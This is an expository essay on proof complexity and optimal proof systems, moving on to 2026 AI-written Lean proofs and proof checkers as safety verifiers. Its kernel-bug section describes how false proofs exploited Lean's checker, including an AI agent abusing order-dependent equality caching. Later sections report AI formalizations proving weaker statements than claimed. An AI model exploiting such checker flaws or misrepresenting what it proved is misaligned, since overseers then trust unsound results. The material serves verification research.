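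With N = 2^1000, a small enough δ might give a derivation of 2^500 symbols, where T needs at least 2^1000.

Most complexity theorists believe all three statements, so the theorem does not single out the one about proof systems. A simpler argument, which Krajíček credits to Emil Jeřábek, shows that the first statement holds unless NP ≠ coNP or E ≠ NE. Diagonalization improves on this by replacing E ≠ NE with a claim at least as strong, that no p-optimal system exists, but it does not produce a better system from a given one.

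### Hard tautologies on demand

A *hard tautology generator* is a program that takes a proof system P and produces a sequence of tautologies with no polynomial-length P-proofs. The sequence has to depend on P, because for any single sequence that a fast program can write down, the trick with rows of zeros gives a proof system with short proofs of its tautologies.

Khaniki's *Jump operators, Interactive Proofs and Proof Complexity Generators* (FOCS 2024) proves that recursive jump operators for TAUT exist if and only if recursive hard tautology generators do. The constructions of 1989 show how to turn each into the other. Adding a generator's formulas for P to P as axioms gives a system that P cannot simulate. For the other direction, let J be a jump operator, and let Q = J(P⁺), where P⁺ is the strong system P(S(P)). The soundness formulas of Q are hard for P. If P had polynomial-length proofs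 of them, so would P⁺, and by Cook's method P⁺ would simulate Q, which contradicts the definition of a jump operator.

Khaniki also showed that it makes no difference whether the program must run in polynomial time or halt on inputs that are not proof systems. Suppose J needs a billion years to process the code of P. We can still immediately write down a system that first runs J on P, then simulates the system J outputs if J finishes in time, and otherwise checks truth tables. J's running time on P does not depend on the formula being proved, so padding the proofs compensates for it.

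The same paper proposes a new candidate jump operator based on interactive proofs, which can convince a randomized checker of any tautology in polynomial time. No known proof system has polynomial-length written proofs of all tautologies, so interaction is a plausible source of shorter proofs. As with the older candidates, no one has proved that the operator always works.

Related work studies *proof complexity generators*. Like the circuits in Ilango's theorem, these stretch short strings into longer ones, and the tautologies again express that a string is not an output. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* describes these tautologies and the soundness formulas as the two known kinds of candidates for tautologies that are hard even in strong systems.

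Cryptography gives a reason to want such formulas. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, for example, without revealing anything else. Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved in 1994 that no such proof can be both a single message and perfectly sound. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025) gets around this by weakening the zero-knowledge requirement. For a chosen proof system L, the message may reveal something, as long as L has no polynomial-length proof that it does.

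Ilango's construction uses false formulas that L cannot quickly prove false. It assumes a somewhat stronger form of the conjecture that no optimal system exists, together with two standard assumptions from complexity theory and cryptography. The conjecture guarantees that for each L some fast program produces suitable formulas, but it does not identify the program. For set theory, Ilango proposes a specific construction and conjectures that it works. A hard tautology generator would turn the code of L into a fast program that produces suitable formulas.

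### A proof system that runs the operator on itself

Egidy's paper of June 2026 gives an oracle relative to which the polynomial hierarchy is infinite and TAUT has neither an optimal proof system nor a recursive jump operator. Relative to this oracle, every proof system has a stronger one, but no program can find a stronger one for every system, even with access to the oracle. So no relativizing argument can answer Khaniki's question positively. An outright negative answer is unlikely soon, because it would include a proof that TAUT has no optimal proof system.

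The construction has to defeat every program J that might be a jump operator. For each J, Egidy defines a proof system W that runs J on W's own code. This is possible because of Stephen Kleene's fixed-point theorem of 1938, which lets us write programs that use their own code. A proof in W consists of a string x and some padding:

1. W computes J(W), which is the code of a supposedly stronger system Q.
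2. W looks in the oracle for a string that gives it permission to imitate Q.
3. If it has permission, and the padding is long enough to cover Q's running time on x, W outputs whatever Q outputs on x.
4. Otherwise, W treats x as a proof in a fixed standard system.

The first step takes the same time for every proof, so W still runs in polynomial time.

Egidy first tries to extend the oracle so that J never halts on some input, or turns some sound system into one that is not a proof system for TAUT. Either would show that J is not a recursive jump operator. If neither is possible, J(W) halts and returns a proof system Q. Egidy then adds the permission string, which lets W simulate Q. J was supposed to return a system that W cannot simulate, so it fails in this case too. The permission string is too long for J to query while computing J(W), so adding it cannot change J's output. Later additions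 to the oracle might make Q unsound, so another kind of string can withdraw the permission.

Without the oracle, W itself would have to determine whether to accept Q's proofs. Suppose W always imitates J(W), where J is the operator that adds a consistency axiom. Then J(W) is the strong proof system of a theory T′ that has the soundness of W as an axiom. T′ can prove that W accepts everything J(W) accepts, so T′ proves that its own strong proof system is sound, and therefore that T′ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent. So J(W) accepts false formulas, and so does W. This means W is not a proof system, and a jump operator may return anything for such an input, so W is not a counterexample to J.

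Egidy still has to make sure that no optimal system exists, and does this by ruling out complete disjoint NP-pairs. For each pair (C, D) and each function f that might reduce other pairs to it, the construction chooses a length n, say 1,000, at which the oracle has no strings yet. Adding a string of this length that starts with 00 puts the input 0ⁿ into a set A, and adding one that starts with 01 puts it into a set B. If some string starting with 00 can be added without f(0ⁿ) ending up in C, then f does not reduce (A, B) to (C, D). The same is true if some string starting with 01 can be added without f(0ⁿ) ending up in D.

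Otherwise, adding any one of the 2^998 strings of the first kind to the oracle puts f(0ⁿ) in C, and adding any one of the 2^998 strings of the second kind puts it in D. Checking a certificate takes only polynomially many oracle queries, perhaps a million, so there is a string of each kind such that neither certificate depends on the other string. Adding both strings puts f(0ⁿ) in both C and D, so the pair is not disjoint. The finished oracle is sparse, so Egidy can combine it with one that makes the hierarchy infinite.

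### Where better systems can be computed

Outside TAUT, better systems are often computable. Messner's sets without optimal proof systems have recursive jump operators, and Egidy shows that this property carries over to harder sets. Suppose A has a recursive jump operator J and f reduces A to B. As in the corresponding proof for optimal systems, any proof system g for B gives a system g′ for A, in which a proof of x consists of x and a g-proof of f(x). Applying J to g′ gives a system h′ that g′ cannot simulate. We then extend g by accepting every h′-proof of x as a proof of f(x). g cannot simulate the extended system, because otherwise g′ would simulate h′.

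Every coNE-hard set, such as the set of true sentences Con_S(n) with n in binary, therefore has a recursive jump operator. According to Egidy, this covers essentially every set known to lack an optimal system. For each of these sets, the proof that no optimal system exists also gives a program for finding better systems.

The result also means that if some set in coNP has a recursive jump operator, TAUT has one too, so researchers can approach TAUT by looking for a set that is easier to handle.

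### Busy Beaver axioms

Monroe describes a single list of theories that would contain a rival for every proof system if no optimal system exists. The list uses the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a k-state Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knows BB(k) can find out whether such a machine ever halts by running it for BB(k) steps.

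An axiom that gives the value of BB(k) can prove that other theories are consistent. For any consistent theory T, some machine searches through all strings and halts if it finds a contradiction in T. If k states are enough for this machine, a finite calculation shows that it is still running after BB(k) steps, and the axiom then implies that it never halts. The calculation may be far too long to write out, but its length does not depend on n, so it does not affect the comparison of proof lengths.

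Let U_k be S¹₂ with the axiom for BB(k) and an axiom that 2^x exists for every x. The second axiom makes it possible to reason in U_k about exponentially long searches. Monroe proves that no optimal proof system exists if and only if every sound theory S of the usual kind lacks, for all sufficiently large k, polynomial-length proofs of Con_{U_k}(n).

The proof is short because it relies on the 1989 theorem. If no optimal system exists, then for each S there is a consistent theory T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). For large k, U_k proves that T is consistent. If S had polynomial-length proofs of Con_{U_k}(n), combining them with this consistency proof would give S polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), which it does not have. Conversely, if P is optimal, S(P) is a universal theory and has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{U_k}(n) for every k.

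This equivalence illustrates how a jump operator could exist without being recursive, though it is not new evidence about whether an optimal system exists. If no optimal system exists, each proof system P fails to simulate P(U_k) once k is large enough. But BB(k) grows faster than any computable function, so no program can generate the list of systems P(U_k), and the theorem gives no way to compute how large k must be for a given P.

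Monroe also considers axioms that are easier to find. One can toss a coin 1,000 times, record the result as a string x, and add to S the axiom "no program shorter than 971 bits prints x". There are fewer than 2^971 such programs, so the axiom is false for fewer than one string in 500 million. Monroe conjectures that if x is long enough and the axiom is true, S needs exponentially long proofs to show that S with the axiom has no short contradiction. If so, coin tosses would nearly always give a stronger proof system. However, the conjecture gives no way to compute how long x has to be. And if a short program does print x, S can prove that it does, so the new theory is inconsistent and its checker accepts every formula.

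## 2026: Fixed checkers meet proofs written by AI

Nobody has found a program that provably turns every checker into a stronger one. People have still replaced checkers when proof-writing software began to use steps that the old format could not express briefly. The clearest case involves satisfiability (SAT) solvers.

### How solvers outgrew their certificates

When a solver finds that no assignment satisfies a formula, it writes a certificate, which is in effect a proof of the formula's negation. A separate and much simpler program checks the certificate, so users do not have to trust the solver. *The strength of the dominance rule* (Kołodziejczyk and Thapen, 2024) describes how the reasoning in solvers has become stronger. Early solvers used a restricted form of resolution, their successors used unrestricted resolution, and later techniques amount to extended resolution. DRAT, which became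 the standard certificate format, is equivalent to extended resolution. The annual SAT competition required DRAT certificates until 2024.

DRAT has trouble with *symmetry breaking*. Suppose a solver has to put ten pigeons in ten holes, one to a hole. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to do this, but they are all equivalent because swapping two pigeons leaves the clauses unchanged. The solver can therefore add constraints that each fix the order of two neighbouring pigeons, and nine of these leave only one arrangement. When a formula has no solution, such constraints can greatly reduce the number of cases the solver has to rule out.

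The constraints exclude 3,628,799 of the formula's solutions, so they do not follow from it. The solver can still add them safely, because if the formula has a solution, it still has one afterward. The first solution in dictionary order obeys every constraint, since swapping two pigeons in it gives another solution, which cannot come earlier.

It is unclear how well DRAT can reproduce this argument, especially for several symmetries at once. In 2023 Bart Bogaerts and colleagues extended VeriPB, which checks proofs written in linear inequalities instead of clauses, with a *dominance rule* that captures the argument directly. The rule allows a new constraint if the certificate shows how to turn any solution that violates it into one that comes earlier in the order.

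Kołodziejczyk and Thapen worked out how much this rule adds by showing that, with dictionary order, the new system and a calculus called G₁ p-simulate each other. G₁ is one level above extended resolution in a hierarchy of calculi with quantifiers over truth values. A single line in G₁ can state that some choice of values for 100 variables makes a formula true, whereas an ordinary formula might have to list all 2^100 choices.

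One half of the equivalence, that G₁ p-simulates the new system, follows from provable soundness. T¹₂ is a theory like S¹₂, except that its induction over NP properties reaches every number, not just the number's length. This lets it prove that every nonempty set recognized by a fast program has a first member. The argument about first solutions needs only this fact, so T¹₂ proves that the dominance rule is sound. G₁ corresponds to T¹₂ as extended resolution corresponds to S¹₂, so this soundness proof implies the simulation.

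The other half uses local search, in which a fast program f repeatedly tries to replace a candidate solution with an earlier one. For any such f, the search must end at a candidate that f cannot improve, though perhaps only after exponentially many steps. A certificate can define f using abbreviations, and the dominance rule then refutes the claim that f improves every candidate. If T¹₂ can prove that the formulas in some family have no solutions, their unsatisfiability follows from the existence of such end points, so VeriPB has short certificates for these formulas.

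At least in the version with dictionary order, VeriPB is therefore stronger than DRAT by more than a polynomial exactly when G₁ is stronger than extended resolution. Nobody has proved that G₁ is stronger. Kołodziejczyk and Thapen argue for it mainly by analogy with fragments of Peano arithmetic, each of which proves the previous one consistent, but ordinary consistency statements do not separate the much weaker theories behind these proof systems. There is also an oracle relative to which some local search problems have no fast algorithm, but this implies nothing directly about the case without an oracle. Kołodziejczyk and Thapen show that extended resolution does not need the new rule for a single symmetry, because it can compute the effect of applying that symmetry any number of times.

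So solver developers adopted a stronger format before anyone knew whether they had to. If G₁ really is stronger, extended resolution is not optimal. If it isn't, DRAT could have proved the same results with polynomially longer certificates, though these might still have been too long to use.

### What Lean's kernel checks

Most of the computer-checked proofs that AI wrote in 2026 use Lean, a proof assistant whose language is far more expressive than any SAT certificate format. Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. Types work much as they do in a programming language, where a function's type may specify that it takes a number and returns a list. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B as a pair and returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean's kernel checks that the term has the type that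 represents the statement.

*Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel can check a term the same way whether a person, a search program or a language model produced it.

Lean's logic is roughly as strong as set theory, so Lean proofs of sentences of the form "A is a tautology" give a strong proof system, P(T), for a powerful theory T. But the kernel sometimes has to compute to check whether two expressions are equal, and a short term can require a very long computation. Making the kernel a polynomial-time checker requires padding the term in proportion to the checking time, as Krajíček and Pudlák did.

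### How long the proofs are

| Lean code | Lines |
|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic | 73,000 |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI | 440,000 |
| Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library | 2.5 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge with Claude | 17.4 million |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million |

The figures for VP ≠ VNP come from 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), and the figure for the Riemann hypothesis comes from Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The other three come from de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). De Moura, who created Lean, adds that people are already proposing mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines.

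Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November with a four-page note and no paper. The code has 175,187 modules, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof terms, and several independent checkers had accepted that file. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

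Compiling code and checking the resulting terms are separate jobs, and checking can be much faster. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura reports that one of the newer checkers checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using eight threads. At the same rate per line, the Riemann proof would take about twelve minutes, although lines vary greatly in how much work they take to check. De Moura also warned in October that the methods for rechecking proofs with external programs did not scale to the largest libraries, partly because every change required rechecking everything.

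Each of these line counts gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof, and the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP show how loose such a bound can be. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and about 1,000 lines of Lean per page, while OpenAI's has 30 pages and nearly 15,000 lines per page. The shorter paper has six times as much code but proves a weaker lower bound on circuit size. The counts also leave out the parts of Mathlib that a proof uses, and a line of source code may expand into a tiny or an enormous term.

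The Riemann proof may be much longer than necessary. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Snyder linked to an announcement, made several months earlier, of a possible human proof with perhaps 2% as many pages. Even if every Lean proof of the hypothesis had millions of lines, this would not rule out that Lean's logic is optimal, because the definition of optimality compares proof lengths over infinitely many statements. Any single true statement has a one-line proof in a checker that includes it as an axiom.

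### Subexponential certificates for every 3-CNF

An algorithm from October 2026 does apply to infinitely many statements. A 3-CNF is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies all of them. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in complexity theory assumed, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0.

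OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic has formalized the result in Lean.

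Let T be a theory, such as the logic of Lean, that proves the algorithm correct. If no assignment satisfies a 3-CNF φ, the algorithm's run on φ ends with a count of 0. Cook's method combines the record of this run with T's proof that the algorithm always counts correctly, producing a certificate in P(T) whose length is polynomial in the number of steps.

A polynomial in 2^o(n) is still 2^o(n). For example, if the run takes 2^(n/log n) steps and the certificate's length is the cube of that, the length is 2^(3n/log n). T has to prove that the algorithm is correct, but not that it is fast, because the certificate contains the whole run.

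Resolution cannot match the new certificates. A random formula with n variables and 6n clauses, each containing three variables, is very unlikely to be satisfiable when n is large. For n = 100, the probability is less than 1 in 40,000. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution nearly always needs at least (1 + ε)^n steps to refute such formulas, for some fixed ε > 0. The length of the resolution proofs therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the new certificates. The pigeonhole formulas had already shown that resolution is not optimal, but they are a very special family, and this gap appears on typical formulas.

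The algorithm's consequences for extended resolution are less clear. If S¹₂ could prove that a run ending in 0 rules out all satisfying assignments, then by the theorem of Cook and Buss, extended resolution would also have certificates of length 2^o(n). A Lean proof of that claim about runs does not show that S¹₂ can prove it, because Lean's logic is far stronger.

These certificates required no change to Lean's kernel. A sufficiently strong theory can use a new algorithm as soon as someone proves the algorithm correct in it, whereas a format like DRAT can only reproduce the algorithm's steps. Similarly, one proof in Lean that VeriPB is sound would let Lean use every VeriPB certificate.

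However, the gain is purely asymptotic, at least with OpenAI's version. Szeider found that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The improved version in an appendix lowers this threshold to the 2^131071 mentioned earlier, but no computer could store a formula that large either. For a random formula with 100 variables, the certificate would record a search through about 10^30 assignments, while an ordinary solver refutes the formula in a fraction of a second.

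### Bugs in the kernel

Comparisons of proof length assume that the checkers are sound. A kernel that accepts a proof of one contradiction will accept a proof of any statement, so by definition it is not a proof system. For years, people found very few such errors in Lean. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants.

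According to release notes from Lean (2026), the developers fixed an error on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the error, and such a program had simpler ways to cheat.

The next error was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, which the kernel accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the auxiliary type that the kernel builds when a definition uses one data type inside another. Some arguments dropped out of that type, so the kernel never checked them, and a nonsensical one led to a proof of a contradiction. Lean's usual interface would have caught the mistake, but a program could send the definition to the kernel directly. The developers published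 a fix an hour after receiving the report on 28 July.

An independent checker called nanoda, written in a different programming language, did inspect these arguments. But a week-old version of nanoda still accepted the false proof. It had an unrelated error in how it handled expressions that extract one part of a larger object, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel had failed to inspect. Two independent checkers are safer than one because a false proof has to exploit an error in each, as this one did.

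Release notes from Lean (2026) for 21 August list more errors. One involved the kernel's equality test, which never wrongly declares two expressions equal but sometimes fails to recognize that they are. The test could therefore accept A = B and B = C but not A = C. But the kernel stored and combined the results of earlier comparisons, so it accepted A = C if it had already checked the other two. An OpenAI agent used this dependence on order to derive a contradiction in two different ways. Nanoda rejected both derivations but accepted a false proof based on another of the errors. A third error was in memory management. A 32-bit counter could overflow after about two billion references to the same object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to get a false proof accepted.

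The Lean developers responded with checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. Claude, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. The official kernel checked the proof, so an error in the kernel could in principle have let a flawed proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also contain errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm.

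Both programs accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers written by other people. They worked on exported proof terms, so no code hidden in the 17.4 million lines could interfere with the checking.

Aaronson thought in November that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses in Lean to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this was happening. By then, people had retracted several AI results without Lean certificates, but none with one. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel error unless someone asked it to. This is reassuring about the proofs published so far, but it is little evidence of what an AI with a strong reason to cheat would do.

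### Proving the intended statement

A sound kernel still checks only that a term proves the formal statement. Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but should not accept any proof of it.

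A mistake that leaves the statement true is harder to notice. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) consider the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all nonnegative a and b. An AI might add the assumption that a and b are at least 1. The new statement is true and has a proof that the kernel accepts, but it does not cover a = 1/2.

An audit examined a campaign to formalize algorithms that multiply integers in fewer than about n log n steps. The project's website marked five of its ten parts as proved, but only three of these established the full claim, and the other two covered only particular constants. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel accepted, but made no progress on the theorem it was supposed to prove.

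OpenAI's October release has similar gaps. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of its 372 problems came with complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers proves a 1960 conjecture in commutative algebra, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI's paper on VP ≠ VNP covers both circuits that compute the permanent exactly and circuits that only approximate it, but its Lean code covers only the exact case, according to 新智元.

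How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions behind it. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already put the statement into Mathlib and examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and the proof itself is the best evidence that they are right. A mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the classification false.

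AI can help with this comparison but does not yet do it reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which models judged whether Lean code matched a mathematical text. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a result had been formalized, the formal statement was weaker than the one in the text. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the results that did match.

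In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection, that Lean code may not support the written proof that comes with it. They gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot wrote a valid Lean proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

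Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. They argue that readers cannot rely on the paper's intermediate steps just because Lean accepted a proof of the result.

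Aaronson has little patience for people who reject a theorem over small deviations between Lean code and a paper. The two positions are compatible, because the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 matters to someone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere but not to someone who needs only the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the translator has to resolve every ambiguity in the text. No program can therefore translate every text correctly. This does not prevent experts from checking the translation of one short statement, and Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) predicts that people will get better at expressing theorems in Lean. A better proof system would not help with translation, because two checkers can accept the same wrongly translated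 statement however much their proofs differ in length.

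## Designing a final verifier for AI provers

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on a proof checker that people can trust even if they do not trust the prover. Some involve building the checker into hardware, where it would be hard to replace. If no optimal proof system exists, then for any such checker there is another that accepts much shorter proofs of some statements. Whether this matters depends on what people use the checker for.

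### Programs that carry proofs

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run machine code from strangers inside its own memory, without slowing the code down by monitoring it. In their method, *proof-carrying code*, the author of the code has to prove that it is safe:

1. The designers of the operating system publish a safety policy. In one example, the system gives a program the address of two words in memory, a tag and a data word. The program may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero.
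2. A fixed procedure works through the program from the last instruction to the first and produces a formula. If the formula is true, no instruction ever violates the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The operating system computes the formula for itself and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, it runs the program at full speed.

For several programs that filter network traffic, checking the safety proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit and the check still succeeds, the program that arrives is still safe.

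The recipient has to trust only the safety policy and the proof checker. Necula (1997) notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that a simple version of the checker takes a couple of pages of code and can handle a different logic if given a different list of declarations. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* later reduced all the trusted code, including the definition of safety, to fewer than 2,700 lines. For comparison, it cites a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines.

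In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend the idea to AI that may be smarter than people. Powerful hardware would refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets the required specifications. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. To show that a checker can be simple, they cite a 300-line Python checker for the formal language Metamath that can check any proof in set theory in linear time.

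In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. At level 8, testers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not covered. Level 9 gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model, and a formal proof of safety makes this bound zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They want at least level 8. For formal proofs they consider level 9 sufficient, because people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

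The checker in these proposals has to be sound, fast and simple enough to inspect. It can be all three without being optimal, but some safe programs might then have no proof of reasonable length that it accepts.

Tegmark and Omohundro overlook proof length in their main argument for relying on proofs. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct, but the proof might have to go through the states one by one. A controller with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a controller could be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down.

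### What a checker that is not optimal would lose

If a sound checker P is not optimal, it remains sound, but for some infinite family of tautologies, another sound checker Q has proofs that are shorter than P's by more than any polynomial.

The difference may be too small to notice at practical sizes. If P-proofs are longer by a factor of m^(log₂ m / 1000), they are only about 1.3 times as long when m is a million. The factor does not reach m until m is 2^1000.

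The family may also contain nothing useful. Some candidates are statements that a very strong theory has no short contradiction, and verifying a pacemaker doesn't require them. The others come from proof complexity generators and look more like safety claims. Each is a claim that no input makes a certain circuit produce a certain output, just as an engineer might claim that no sensor reading makes a controller open a valve. But these circuits are designed to hide which outputs are possible. Engineers would normally avoid such designs, though an attacker might use them. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors in AI models that are cryptographically hard to detect. Proving that a particular model has no backdoor could be hard for similar reasons, but this is a guess.

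Unlike mathematicians, people who need a safe program can also change the program until it is easy to prove safe. Suppose a program reads entry i of a list with 100 entries, and it is hard to prove that i is never greater than 100. The programmer can add an instruction that stops the program if it is, and the proof becomes trivial. Necula suggests adding such checks automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly recommend that AI write programs and their proofs together, and expect the final programs not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

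So a safety engineer might never need the shorter proofs unless they want to replace the checker itself. In that case, they need to know that the new checker is sound.

### The upgrade dilemma

Suppose people have for years used a checker P, the strong proof system of a theory T, as Lean is for its own logic. An AI then proposes a new checker Q with much shorter proofs. Before switching, they ask for a proof in P that Q never accepts a false formula.

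If T proves that Q is sound, Cook's simulation argument shows that P already has a proof of everything Q proves, at most polynomially longer. The same is true if T has no general proof of soundness but has, for each n, a proof of polynomial length that Q makes no mistakes on proofs of up to n symbols. This leaves two possibilities:

- If P can certify Q in either of these ways, switching to Q shortens proofs at most polynomially.
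- If switching to Q shortens some proofs by more than that, P cannot certify Q in either way, and people need another reason to trust it.

This theorem holds for any such P and Q, whether or not an optimal system exists. If P is optimal, the second case never arises. If no optimal system exists, the second case arises for every P, and the soundness of the better checker is always among the statements that P cannot prove briefly.

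A polynomial saving can still be very valuable. Suppose Q takes m² steps to check a proof of m symbols. Translating a Q-proof of a million symbols into P means recording a trillion steps, so the Q-proof is at least a million times shorter than its translation. For many purposes, this could determine whether people can store the proof. In principle, such an upgrade requires no new trust, because P has certified it.

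A larger saving requires an assumption beyond T, such as an axiom that T is consistent or an axiom about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians have informal reasons for accepting such axioms. But an AI might be the one arguing for the axiom, and people introduced the checker so that they would not have to rely on an AI's informal arguments.

It is also difficult to find out whether an upgrade shortens proofs more than polynomially. T cannot prove that any family of tautologies needs P-proofs of more than linear length, because this would show that T is consistent. T therefore cannot prove in general that P needs replacing. P might still have short proofs of lower bounds on the length of its own proofs of individual formulas, but Pudlák says it is widely open whether proof systems can do this, except for resolution. People might have to accept a new axiom without knowing whether the old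 checker's proofs would have been at most polynomially longer.

### Milawa's tower of checkers

Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how the prover starts with a simple checker and installs ten more, each with more powerful rules.

The original checker accepts only the primitive steps of the logic, so even reversing "A or B" to "B or A" takes more than one step. To install a new checker, the user gives a "switch" command. The kernel executes it only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the *fidelity claim*: whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is some proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts.

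The level 2 checker adds 26 simple rules. The proof of its fidelity claim can use only primitive steps, and it takes up 1.7 gigabytes with all its supporting theorems. Later levels add rules for equality, case analysis and rewriting, and a single step at level 11 can carry out a whole sequence of proof-search tactics. Davis and Myreen built proofs of one moderately difficult theorem at different levels and measured their size in conses, the pairs from which Lisp programs build data.

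| Level | Size of proof (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | 27 | 163 |

In practice, a certified upgrade can offer gains like those between levels 2 and 11, where the proof becomes about 300 times smaller and the time to check it falls from almost nine hours to under three minutes. At level 1, building the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

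The fidelity claim differs from soundness in one important way. It guarantees that a proof in the original system exists, but puts no limit on its length. For statements other than tautologies, such a switch can therefore save far more than a polynomial factor. Let D be a version of the sentence in Friedman's lower bound, "the original checker accepts no proof of D with 2^1000 or fewer symbols". If the original logic is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, D is true and all its proofs are longer than that. But there is a short proof that D has a proof:

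- If D has a proof of at most 2^1000 symbols, then it has a proof.
- If it does not, then D is true, and one can prove it by listing all the strings of that length and checking each one.

A new checker that accepts D without any argument therefore satisfies the fidelity claim, whose proof is short. After the switch, D has a one-line proof. Rohit Parikh discovered this kind of speed-up for Peano arithmetic in 1971.

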